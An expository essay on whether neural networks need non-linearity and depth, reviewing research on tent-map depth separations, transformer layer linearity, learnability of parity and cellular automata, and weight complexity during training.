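The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1, so its graph is a tent. Suppose this output feeds into a second copy of the same two neurons. As x goes from 0 to ½, the second copy receives every value from 0 to 1, so the graph of its output is a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, it receives the same values in reverse, which produces another tent. Each further copy doubles the number of tents. Ten copies use 20 neurons and produce 1,024 straight pieces. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron adds at most one bend, so the same function needs at least 1,023 neurons.

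Matus Telgarsky used functions of this kind to prove that some deep networks do things that shallower ones can't do without vastly more neurons. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (Safran and Lee, 2021) describes a family of such results. One concerns a more natural function, which gives 1 if a point lies within a certain distance of the centre and 0 otherwise. The obvious way to compute it takes two non-linear steps, first calculating something that grows with the distance and then comparing it with a threshold. Safran and Lee prove that, for certain distributions of points with d coordinates, a network with a single non-linear layer can't get its error below about 1/d⁴ unless its number of neurons grows exponentially with d.

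The tent map is extremely reducible, although it might look like a case of great complexity arising from simple non-linear parts. Multiplying x by 512, taking the distance to the nearest whole number, and doubling it gives the result of ten copies directly. The 1,024 pieces also repeat one another, and twenty neurons have far too few weights to give them independent slopes. Depth saves neurons here because the function has a short description, and it would save none for a function whose list of slopes can't be compressed.

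The pieces also multiply only for particular weights. If we halve both outer weights, the tent is only ½ high, so the second copy never receives an input above ½, where it bends. It and every later copy pass their input on unchanged, so ten copies still produce only two pieces.

A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions, and within each region it is affine. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Boris Hanin and David Rolnick proved that with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line through the input space grows in proportion to the number of neurons, rather than exponentially with depth. After training, the counts were still far below the exponential maximum. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), they found the same when they trained networks to memorise data, a task that should favour having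 as many regions as possible.

"Few" is relative, because the total can still be enormous when the input has hundreds of dimensions. But typical networks fall far short of the growth that the tent map shows is possible, and Safran and Lee note that gradient methods have trouble learning Telgarsky's function.

### Language models with fewer non-linearities

A transformer is non-linear in several places. Its feed-forward layers have activation functions, often GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. Its normalisation steps divide each list of numbers by the list's own spread to rescale it to a standard size. Its attention layers use softmax, which turns relevance scores into positive weights that add up to one.

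Companies would like to run language models on encrypted text, so that they never see what the customer wrote, but non-linear operations on encrypted numbers are very slow. Producing one token with a small GPT-2 model took over eight minutes. In *AERO*, Jha and Reagen (2024) therefore tried to remove as many non-linearities as possible. They trained versions of the same model from scratch on computer code, each with different non-linearities missing, and compared their perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

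| Non-linearities left in the model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Softmax, normalisation and GELU | 2.69 |
| Softmax, normalisation and ReLU | 2.76 |
| Softmax and ReLU | 2.94 |
| Softmax and GELU | 3.20 |
| Softmax only | 3.48 |
| Softmax only, with an extra training penalty | 3.21 |

At first, the softmax-only model didn't train because its internal values grew too large. Jha and Reagen fixed this by adding learned scaling factors to the feed-forward layers. The extra penalty in the last row discourages attention layers from spreading their attention evenly over all earlier tokens. The two weight matrices in each feed-forward layer had no activation function between them, so they could be multiplied into one, like A and B above. Deleting six of the twelve merged layers raised the perplexity only from 3.48 to 3.54.

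A language model with no activation functions can have a perplexity only about 19% higher than one that has them, which is a real loss but far from collapse. However, Jha and Reagen mainly measured perplexity, on models with fewer than a billion weights, so we don't know which capabilities suffered. A softmax-only transformer is also still highly non-linear, because attention compares tokens by multiplying numbers computed from one with numbers computed from another.

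Removing the softmax would still leave these products. "Linear attention" has no softmax, but it is not linear in its input. It multiplies three quantities that each depend on the input, so doubling the input multiplies the output by eight. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) fitted linear attention layers to the outputs of trained softmax layers and reported that they could often replace the originals. The approximation improved as the inputs got larger, except in the first layer.

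Normalisation seems to matter more for learning than for what the network does afterwards. Jha and Reagen's ReLU model did noticeably worse when it was trained without normalisation. But in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni (2025) removed normalisation from trained GPT-2 models during a short period of further training, and the loss rose only slightly at every size. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes the same operation on a similar model with a different form of attention, where replacing all 25 normalisation steps with fixed affine maps raised the loss by 0.0087. In Jha and Reagen's models, going without normalisation from the start raised it by about 0.06. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ, but it suggests that what a network needs in training isn't necessarily part of how it works.

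### Keeping track of swaps

It also matters where the non-linearity is. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. Traditional recurrent networks apply an activation function in each update. State-space models, a newer type that includes S4 and Mamba, use an update that is linear in the state:

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

Here h is the state, x is the input, and A and B are matrices. Non-linear functions come only between layers, which makes it much easier to process many steps at once. In S4, A is the same at every step. In Mamba, A depends on the input but is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the state by its own factor without mixing them.

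In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) asked whether these models can track five balls in a row through a written series of swaps, such as first and third, then third and fifth. The order of the swaps matters. If we swap positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3, the first ball ends up third. In the opposite order, it ends up second. Mamba updates its state with diagonal matrices, whose product is the same in any order, which suggests that it will have trouble with this task.

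That is only an intuition, because several layers together can partly make up for it. Merrill and colleagues instead prove that S4 and Mamba, with a fixed number of layers, can compute only what a certain class of circuits with a fixed number of steps can compute. Most researchers believe that such circuits can't track five objects through arbitrarily many swaps, although nobody has proved it. Transformers have the same limit.

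In their experiments, traditional recurrent networks with one layer solved a close relative of this problem at every length tested. S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer. This was also true of a simpler problem that the fixed-step circuits can solve, so the theorem is probably not the whole explanation.

Merrill and colleagues found that a model can learn this task without non-linear updates. They let the input determine the whole matrix A, including the entries off the diagonal, while keeping the updates linear in the state. A one-layer model of this kind learned the task as well as the traditional network did. Each rearrangement can have its own matrix, and multiplying the matrices keeps track of the balls.

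The state can be small. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points out that n − 1 numbers are enough for n objects, so four are enough for five balls. Tracking is harder if the swaps are uncertain. One approach is to store a probability for each of the 120 possible orders. If the text reveals where one ball is, some orders become impossible, and the probabilities of the others have to increase so that they add up to one again. The size of each increase depends on the current state, so the input term Bx, which depends only on the input, can't supply it.

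Each update in these models is linear in the previous state, but the output is not a linear function of the inputs. After two steps the state contains the product A₂A₁, where the first input determines A₁ and the second determines A₂. One input therefore changes the effect of another, as in exclusive-or, but through multiplication instead of an activation function.

### How linear is a trained transformer?

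The title *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* seems to challenge the view that non-linearity explains what these models can do. In that paper, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) recorded the residual stream before and after each layer, for many tokens, and found the linear map that best predicted the second recording from the first. Their linearity score is 1 minus the share of the variation that this map does not predict. It was close to 1 for every model they tested, with a headline figure of 0.99.

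Most of this comes from the residual stream. A layer adds its result to the stream, so the stream after the layer is mostly the stream from before it. Suppose the stream is a vector of length 10 and the layer adds a vector of length 1, at right angles to the stream and with no linear relation to it. A linear map that copies the old stream will miss only one part in 101 of the variation, so the score will be 0.99 even though nothing the layer computed was linear.

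Razzhigaev and colleagues recognise this. They found that layers add relatively little to the stream, and that the linearity scores fell considerably when they looked only at what each layer had added. They also tried a training penalty that happened to make layers less linear, and the resulting models did somewhat better on language tests. The larger model's average score on a standard set of tests rose from 43.3 to 46.1. The penalty might have helped for other reasons, but the result doesn't suggest that the non-linearity was useless.

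A fairer test looks at the feed-forward layers alone. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) found that in BERT, an older language model, a linear map left 30 to 60% of the variation in these layers' output unexplained. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) ran a similar test on three small twelve-layer models. An affine map explained between 22% and 99.6% of the variation in output, depending on the layer, and very linear layers were sometimes close to very non-linear ones.

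GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same size and activation function, yet the affine map explained 95% of the second layer in GPT-2 and 45% in Pythia. Whipp concludes that linearity is learned and doesn't come from the architecture. The comparison only partly supports this, because the two models differ in other ways, such as whether attention and feed-forward layers run one after the other or side by side. It does show that we can't tell how non-linear a layer is from its activation function.

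These percentages can also mislead. GPT-2's most linear layer scored 99.6% because a single direction in its output varies far more than the rest. For the median output number, the affine map explained only 16%. A small error can also make a model much worse. In the third model, llama-160m, an affine map explained 96% of the first layer, but replacing the layer with that map raised perplexity from about 41 to about 117.

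Whipp also looked for what the affine map was missing by adding a limited number of products of inputs, the kind of term that lets a linear model compute exclusive-or. This usually recovered less than one percentage point of the variation. Whipp takes this to mean that the remainder is more complicated or more spread out. That is reasonable, but the layer could still be decomposable. GPT-2's feed-forward layers have 3,072 hidden neurons, and a handful of products would fail to capture them even if each neuron did a single clear job with its own threshold.

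### Cheap one at a time, expensive together

The most direct way to test how much a model needs its non-linearity is to remove it and measure how much worse the model gets. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced feed-forward layers one at a time with fitted affine maps. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, the least harmful replacement raised perplexity by 1.6%, and replacing the last layer raised it by 12.3%. In GPT-2 Large, no single replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. But replacing the first layer of Pythia-2.8B raised it by 513%.

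The small increases in perplexity from replacing single layers can't be added up to predict the effect of replacing many. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of twelve middle layers raised perplexity by at most about 2.5%. If these increases simply compounded, replacing all twelve would raise it by about 34%. The actual increase was 246%, which further training reduced to 72%.

Some of the excess may come from the method. Balogh fitted each map to the activity of the intact network, so once the early layers have changed, the later maps receive inputs they were not fitted to. The layers may also be able to compensate for one another, in which case each would look dispensable when removed alone.

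Balogh goes further and claims that some of the non-linearity was actively harmful. After he replaced four middle layers and trained GPT-2 Medium further, its perplexity was 10.2% lower than the original's. Longer training increased the reduction to 13.5%. However, the ordinary model improved by 14.8% with further training and no replacement, so the replacement itself seems to have done slightly more harm than good. A version with learned gates, which mixed the linear and non-linear paths in those four layers, did beat the ordinary model, improving by 17.3%. This suggests a more modest claim, that the model would be better off with less non-linearity in some places.

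A model can be close to linear on average and still need non-linearity for some tokens. In the middle of GPT-2 Medium, making one layer affine raised the loss by only 0.003 for the median token. For one token in twenty it rose by 0.45 or more, so the probability of the correct next token fell by over a third. Balogh couldn't find a fixed list of tokens that needed the non-linear layer. Tokens that needed it in one set of Wikipedia articles mostly didn't in another (the correlation was 0.04). Whether a token needs it seems to depend on the context.

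All of these models are small by current standards, and it isn't clear what happens in larger ones. Balogh found that within the Pythia family, replacing a layer typically did less harm as models got bigger, apart from the first layer, where replacement was disastrous. Whipp tested two layers of a model with 1.1 billion weights and found them much less linear than those of the small models. An affine map explained only 4 to 7% of their output.

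### A different matrix for every input

ReLU networks of any size can also be called linear in a local sense. Near almost any input, the network is exactly affine, because small changes don't switch any neurons on or off. But the slope can differ between regions, so a single affine function may not describe the whole network. For example, applying the tent map twice gives 0.8 for both x = 0.2 and x = 0.3, but the slope is 4 near 0.2 and −4 near 0.3. Raising x by 0.01 therefore increases the output to 0.84 in the first case and decreases it to 0.76 in the second.

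Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied a related idea to language models with up to 70 billion weights. Most of the non-linear steps in these models multiply the input by something that depends on the input. If we run a model on one text, freeze those multipliers at the values they had, and combine everything else, we get a set of matrices that reproduces the model's output for that text with an error of around one part in a million.

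The same trick works on x². If we freeze one of the two factors at 3, we get the linear function 3x, which correctly gives 9 at x = 3. At x = 4 it gives 12 instead of 16. It also fails to describe how x² changes near 3, where the slope is 6, not 3. This is a weaker kind of linearity than a ReLU network has. Golden says that the matrices are exact only for the input that produced them, that they can be completely different a short distance away, and that the model is not piecewise linear.

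For any non-zero input and any output, some matrix turns one into the other, so we can learn only from what these matrices contain, not from the fact that they exist. Golden found that for the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the most important directions in the matrices corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". That may help to explain one prediction. To explain a capability, we would also have to know how the model arrives at a suitable matrix for each new text, and all of the non-linearity is in that step.

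## Can training find functions that do not break into simpler steps?

A network may be unable to learn a function that it can represent. Ten copies of the tent map need only 20 neurons, but gradient descent still has to find the right weights, and it has no slope to follow if no small change to the weights affects the loss. This matters for Wolfram's and Havlík's arguments because a network's capabilities come from the functions that training found, which may be much simpler than those the network could represent.

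### A task with no slope

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, built a task of this kind from a fractal. The construction starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, in each of n rounds, removes the middle third of every remaining piece. This leaves 2ⁿ short intervals, which approximate the Cantor set. The network has to distinguish points inside these intervals from points in the gaps. A deep network can do this with ten neurons per layer and about two layers per round. Much like the tent map, it folds the two halves of the set on top of each other, so later layers can process both at once. A network with one hidden layer needs a number of neurons that grows exponentially with n.

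Whether training succeeds depends on which gaps the "no" points come from. Even a shallow network can learn the widest gaps. But suppose all the "no" points come from the tiny gaps that the last round opened. Each piece from the round before then contains equal numbers of "yes" and "no" points, with the same average position. These pieces are so short that the bends of a randomly initialised network almost certainly all miss them, so the network is a straight line on each piece. A straight line can't separate two groups with the same average position, and the slopes of the loss cancel to zero. For a network with 100 layers of ten neurons, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's bound implies that 35 rounds are enough to make this at least 95% likely, even though the same network could represent the set perfectly.

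Noise from the random choice of examples would still move the weights a little, but the loss is flat almost everywhere, so the noise is very unlikely to move them to useful values.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also trained networks on a two-dimensional Cantor set with five rounds. When the "no" points were spread evenly over the rounds, a wide enough five-layer network made almost no errors, and deeper networks did better than shallower ones. Accuracy fell sharply as more of the points came from the finest gaps. Wide networks learned a different fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, in both cases. Five rounds of the triangle produce only 243 pieces, compared with 1,024 for the Cantor set, so it may have been too easy.

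### Better than guessing

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that if shallow networks can do no better than chance on a task, gradient-based training of a deep network will fail on it too. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved a version of this in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021).

The theorem concerns a series of functions, numbered by n, that get harder as n grows and output only 1 or −1. A class of networks "weakly approximates" the series if its best network always beats a trivial one, which outputs zero for every input, by at least 1/p(n), where p is some polynomial such as n² or n³. For a network that outputs only 1 and −1, an advantage of 0.01 means getting just 50.5% of the answers right. The advantage may also shrink as n grows, but not exponentially. Under the theorem, if networks with two hidden layers can't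 weakly approximate the functions, gradient descent on a deep network barely improves on its starting loss in any polynomial number of steps.

The proof works by showing that the gradient is close to zero. With the loss that Malach and colleagues use, the gradient for each weight at the start of training is roughly the target multiplied by how much the network's output responds to that weight, averaged over all inputs. This response is a function of the input, and with standard starting weights it doesn't change too steeply from one input to the next, so a very wide network with two hidden layers can approximate it. If the response matched the target even slightly better than chance, the approximation would too, and we assumed that no such network does. So the gradient must be tiny for every weight. The first training step therefore barely changes the weights, and the same argument applies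 to the next step.

Gradient descent therefore can't learn the tent map (strictly, a version that outputs 1 or −1) when the number of copies is large, even on a network deep enough to represent it.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread uniformly over a cube whose dimension stays fixed while n grows, and the shallow networks in the comparison may have widths exponential in that dimension. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes ReLU, though Malach and colleagues expect that the proof could be extended. Most importantly, the theorem covers gradient descent that uses the exact average gradient over all inputs. The proof doesn't carry over to real training, which uses small random batches of examples.

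A second theorem covers every algorithm that learns only from averages over the data, measured with limited precision. Such an algorithm can efficiently beat chance on a family of functions if and only if a linear model can beat chance on that family using some fixed list of features of polynomial length.

### A low bar

The theorem gives only a necessary condition for learning to start, and does not determine how complicated the network will be when training ends. A function that a shallow network gets right 50.5% of the time meets this condition, even if every further improvement needs great depth.

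Deeper networks also learn some functions that shallower ones don't. Safran and Lee proved this for their function that detects whether a point lies within a certain distance of the centre. Gradient descent reaches any desired accuracy in polynomial time on a network with one hidden layer and an extra non-linearity at the output. Without the extra non-linearity, standard gradient descent gets stuck at a fixed error unless it runs for exponentially long. The proof applies to data that is symmetric around the centre and to training that adjusts only the output neuron, leaving the hidden layer at its random starting weights.

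*Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) compares how much data networks with one and two hidden layers need to learn a function. The function multiplies two lists of d numbers entry by entry, adds up the products and feeds the total into a zigzag that oscillates faster as d grows. Networks with two hidden layers can learn it from a number of examples that grows as a polynomial in d, while those with one hidden layer need exponentially many. Parkinson and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, any function that networks with one hidden layer can learn from polynomially many examples can also be learned that way with two. The polynomial for their function is enormous (d¹⁵, so 10¹⁵ for d = 10, before any constants), although they expect that a better proof would lower it. They also assume an idealised learner that always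 finds the best trade-off between fitting the data and keeping the weights small, so the result doesn't show whether gradient descent would learn the function.

These results show that depth can still be an advantage when a network has to learn the function. But in both cases the function that needs depth consists of one fairly simple step followed by another, so the results are weak evidence that networks succeed by finding functions that do not break into simpler steps.

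### Parity

Parity extends exclusive-or to more inputs. It is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Someone who knows any two of three bits can still only guess their parity, because changing the remaining bit always changes the parity. For example, if the first two bits are 1 and 0, the parity is 1 when the third is 0, and 0 when the third is 1.

This gives gradient descent very little information about the target. A learner may have to find out which of d bits count towards the parity, and there are 2ᵈ possible choices. Any two of these parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. For nearly all of them, the average of the target times the network's response to a change in one weight is therefore close to zero. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* that the variance of the gradient across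 possible targets is at most a constant divided by 2ᵈ. With 30 bits there are about a billion parities, and the part of the gradient that depends on the right answer is typically no more than about one 33,000th of the gradient's maximum size. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) reports that a network did no better than guessing on 30-bit parities.

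That bound is an average over all parities, so it doesn't rule out that a network could easily learn a particular one, such as the parity of all the bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) shows that, for any fixed parity over enough bits, a ReLU network with one hidden layer learns nothing meaningful when trained by gradient descent with small random disturbances.

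Yet parity breaks into very simple steps. The two-state machine for the Thue–Morse sequence computes it one digit at a time. Parity is also easy to learn by other means. Each example gives an equation about which bits count, and solving d independent equations identifies them. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, even proved that gradient descent can learn parities if it uses small enough batches and a carefully constructed starting network that doesn't depend on the parity in question, though ordinary training doesn't start from such a network.

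So training can fail to find even a function that breaks into very simple steps. With parity, partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. A network that correctly combines 29 of the 30 relevant bits is right exactly half the time, no better than one that ignores its input. Wolfram's random mutations would face the same problem, since none of the first 29 correct changes would improve the score. He expects some random change to help almost always, which is wrong here, though he accepts that more powerful systems are harder to train.

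### Staircases

*The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) describes functions whose output, unlike parity, can be partly predicted from only some of the relevant inputs. If we write each bit as 1 or −1, parity becomes a product, such as x₁x₂x₃. The staircase functions add the smaller products that lead up to it, as in x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The table gives the average output when we know only some of the inputs.

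| What we know | Average of x₁x₂x₃ | Average of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All three are 1 | 1 | 3 |

With the staircase function, x₁ helps predict the output on its own. Knowing x₂ alone does not help predict the average output, but it helps once we know x₁, and x₃ helps once we know both. Each term the network learns makes the next one easier to find. Abbe and colleagues prove that a form of gradient-based training learns such functions in polynomial time by combining simpler features from earlier layers into more complex ones. The proof covers a method that trains the network layer by layer, changing one weight at a time. Their experiments suggest that ordinary training also works on a standard deep network.

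Training can reach a function in which many inputs interact this way, and in doing so it builds features out of simpler ones, which is what interpretability researchers hope to find. But a network could also improve through a series of useful changes, as Wolfram's grids did, and end up with a mechanism that nobody can understand.

### Supplying the steps

If a function has no staircase, the training data can supply the intermediate steps. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies and colleagues (2022) trained networks to output intermediate results on the way to a parity. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, these could be the parity of the first pair (1), the parity of the second pair (0), and the parity of those two results (1). Each step involves only two bits, and 30 bits contain 435 pairs, so the data has to single out one of 435 possibilities instead of one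 of a billion. Wies and colleagues prove that with these extra labels, the network's size and the number of examples and updates only need to grow polynomially.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a similar result for a one-layer transformer. If training scores the intermediate parities and feeds the model the correct earlier steps, one update is enough to learn the task. When the model has to rely on its own earlier steps, it can still learn efficiently if it gets additional data for checking them. Without intermediate labels, any gradient-based method with limited precision needs a great many updates.

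The intermediate labels do not change the final answer for any input, so the function is as non-linear and complex as before. In these experiments, training succeeded only when the data included these labels, so somebody had to know the decomposition in advance.

The evidence for a step can be indirect. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small transformers on cellular automata, including rule 150, under which a cell's next colour is the parity of its own colour and those of its neighbours. Gray excluded one of the eight rows in the rule's table from scoring. Changing any one cell reverses the outcome, so guessing the excluded row from the most similar rows gives the wrong answer. But when the model predicted four consecutive steps, a mistake on that row caused errors in later cells that Gray did score.

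The model recovered the missing row from this in 8 of 80 runs, and in 47 of 60 when Gray trained it for longer on the patterns that had failed at first. With a larger rule and eight of its 32 rows missing, all ten runs succeeded when training passed the model's uncertain predictions from each step to the next, and none of the ten succeeded when the model predicted only one step. Rule 150 has shortcuts (after four steps, each cell is the parity of three starting cells), so these results are evidence about how networks learn rules, not about irreducible processes.

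### Predicting processes that seem to have no shortcut

Learning a single step of an automaton is a different task from predicting its long-run behaviour. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) reports training a network on rule 110, which can imitate any computer, and argues that the network's architecture therefore has the same power. But the network learned a table with eight rows. The power comes from applying that table repeatedly, so training didn't have to find anything irreducible.

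Learning to jump several steps ahead is much harder. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, proposed Conway's Game of Life as a test of whether networks can learn hidden intermediate steps. Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, found that minimal networks never learned to predict the game three or more steps ahead. They suspect that its unpredictability is the cause, and report similar behaviour with genetic algorithms, which search by mutation and selection. But three steps is a short computation that a network could do by applying the one-step rule three times. The failure therefore looks like a problem with the search rather than a case of irreducibility, and larger networks might well succeed.

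In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) gave transformers ten successive states of a 20-cell automaton and asked for a later state. Each cell depended on five cells in the previous state, and the test used rules that had not appeared in training. A four-layer model got 96% of cells right in the next state, 80% when it had to skip one state, and under 75% when it had to skip two or three. Giving the model the rule made its predictions almost perfect on the first two tasks but hardly helped with the others.

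More layers did help when Burtsev trained models to predict four successive states at once. The models needed two layers to predict the first state accurately, four for the second, seven for the third and ten for the fourth. We would expect this if the layers carry out the steps in order, although the evidence comes from the models' accuracy, not from looking inside them. Working in steps is also plausible because the tables are much smaller. A table for one step has 32 rows, while a table that jumps four steps ahead has 131,072 because the outcome depends on 17 cells. All the models did better when they predicted one state at a time and used each prediction as input for the next.

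The clearest comparison is in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). Finzi, Qiu and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a 64-cell automaton after 48 steps, directly from its starting state, for three equally short rules.

- Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. After 48 steps, each cell has the colour that started 48 places to its left. The model learned this quickly.
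- With rule 30, the model learned nothing that helped it predict the outcome.
- Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel and collide. The loss fell slowly, and the model learned to predict part of the outcome.

So the model found a complete shortcut where one exists, made no progress where none is known, and learned partial regularities in between. Finzi and colleagues think that with rule 54 it learned the travelling patterns and how they collide, as a person would. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the loss rather than finding the patterns inside the model.

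A model can learn Rule 30 over short runs. Finzi and colleagues also had a model predict eight steps of it, and the model did about as well as possible. They wrote out a program that shows how a transformer can compute those steps. Working backwards from the result to the starting state was harder. In another experiment, they ran four steps and hid some of the starting cells. The model eventually reached the best possible loss, but the computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the model tried every possible combination and ruled out those that didn't fit.

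These results give some reason to doubt the claim that irreducibility produces capability. When a process seemed to have no shortcut, the models carried out the steps if there were few enough of them, and otherwise failed. This fits Wolfram's concession about irreducible tasks, but it doesn't test his claim that irreducible computation is the raw material for other tasks.

We also don't know for certain that these processes lack shortcuts. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that predicting rule 110 requires simulating every step in sequence, because the problem is among the hardest that one computer can solve in a reasonable time. This difficulty rules out an enormous speed-up from parallel computing only if P ≠ NC, an unproved belief that Hoang and Guerraoui also rely on. Even then, a more modest speed-up would be possible.

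### Shortcuts in pseudorandom numbers

Networks sometimes find shortcuts in sequences that look random. A linear congruential generator, a common way to make pseudorandom numbers, multiplies the previous number by a constant a, adds another constant c and keeps the remainder after division by a modulus m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 0, it produces 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8 and so on. These numbers alternate between even and odd, and their remainders after division by 4 repeat the cycle 0, 3, 2, 1.

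*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (Tao et al., 2025) found that transformers learn to use this kind of structure. With a fixed modulus of up to 2³², the models could predict sequences whose values of a and c they had not seen in training. They did this by splitting the modulus into its factors and processing the numbers digit by digit. When the modulus was also new, the models first estimated it from the sequence, and accuracy rose sharply at three layers.

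Permuted congruential generators scramble the output further and pass much harder statistical tests. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) reports that transformers can predict these too, for moduli between 2¹⁴ and 2²². The number of earlier terms they needed for 90% accuracy grew as the square root of the modulus, so a modulus four times as large required twice as many. Training on larger moduli started from the weights of a model trained on a smaller one, so the model could build on what it had learned from an easier version of the problem. Unlike these two kinds of generator, cryptographic generators are designed to resist a determined attacker. If they work as intended, no efficient method can tell their output from random bits.

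## Do networks become more complex or simpler as they learn?

Before training, a network's weights are random or pseudorandom numbers. Finzi and colleagues explain that JAX, a programming library for training networks, generates them by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a short seed as the key. The seed and the encryption program together are a short description of the weights, but without the seed, nobody can compress the weights in practice. The untrained network is also useless, so incompressibility alone doesn't make a network capable.

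Training might still replace useless complexity with a useful kind. To check this, we have to distinguish the complexity of the weights from the complexity of the function they compute. If the last layer's weights are all zero, for instance, the network outputs zero for every input, however random the other weights are. Training can hardly raise the complexity of the weights, because the initial random weights are already about as complex as weights of a given precision can be, but it can make the function more complex or simpler.

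### Estimating the shortest description

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case. We could try running every short program to see which ones print the object, but some programs run forever, and no method can identify all of these in advance. A compression program such as gzip gives only an upper limit on the complexity. If gzip shrinks a file to a tenth of its size, the file has a short description, but a file it fails to shrink may have one too, as the digits of pi do.

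*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, based on a theorem that objects with short descriptions appear often when a computer runs randomly chosen programs. A pattern that appears once in 1,024 runs has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that appears once in a million runs has about 20. Researchers can therefore estimate the complexity of very small patterns by running huge numbers of tiny programs and counting how often each pattern appears. The largest survey of this kind covered over 26 trillion programs and took 450 days of processor time.

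A network is far too big for such a survey, so Bakhtiarifard and colleagues cut it into pieces. They first round every weight to one of 256 levels, so each weight becomes eight binary digits. They collect the first digits of all the weights in one grid, the second digits in another, and so on, and cut each grid into blocks of four by four digits. Then they look up each block's complexity and add up the results. A repeated block adds very little to the total, since eight copies add only three bits more than one. Finally, they divide the total by the total for random weights, so a score of 100% means the trained weights look no simpler than random ones.

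This method can't detect a pattern that spans several blocks unless whole blocks repeat, or a pattern that connects the first digits with the second. There are only 65,536 possible blocks, and random weights produce about 90% of them by the time a network has 2.4 million weights. After that, the estimate grows mainly by counting repeats, which makes it less sensitive for large networks. The estimate also depends on how the weights are laid out. In one image network, separating the weights of each small filter, without changing their values, raised the score for the leading digits by up to 12.5 percentage points.

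### Weights before and after training

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues trained four simple networks, with 0.6 to 13.7 million weights, to recognise small pictures of clothing. Networks trained on more pictures did better on new ones and had simpler weights. The effect was strongest in the largest network, whose complexity fell to about 5% of its starting value.

Weight decay could explain some of this result, which otherwise looks like strong evidence that learning is a kind of compression. The training used weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. A network with 13.7 million weights probably has far more than it needs for this task. If most of them end up near zero, they are easy to compress whether or not the rest have any structure. A network trained on more pictures also takes more steps in each pass through them, so weight decay is applied more times. There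 may be a deeper connection between small weights and simplicity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that the two are closely tied in networks that apply the same layers in a loop, though only if training finds the best possible solution.

The same method gives much less dramatic results for networks that other people had trained. Across 100 image models with up to 100 million weights, the median score for the first digits was 89%, and the last digits looked as random as before training. Even the 89% depends on an arbitrary choice of how many extreme weights Bakhtiarifard and colleagues capped before rounding. The median fell to 78% when they capped fewer and to 35% when they capped none.

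For example, suppose that a network's weights lie between −1 and 1, so that the first digit records whether a weight is above or below 0. Adding a single weight of 5 would move the middle of the range to 2. All the other weights would then have the same first digit, and the score would drop sharply.

Rounding the weights gives clearer evidence. Five image models that normally store 32 digits per weight kept most of their accuracy with four to six, without retraining. Most of the random-looking digits in each weight therefore add almost nothing to what the network can do. The useful digits may still be hard to compress. At a score of 89%, even the first digits look mostly random, either because they are or because the estimate misses their pattern.

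### Overfitting and grokking

The complexity of the weights doesn't always fall. In the clothing task, it fell at first and then rose as the network began to overfit. A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones, often because it is memorising the training examples.

In Pythia language models with 70 million to a billion weights, the complexity of the weights' first digits stayed nearly flat during most of the learning. It fell only after the loss had levelled off.

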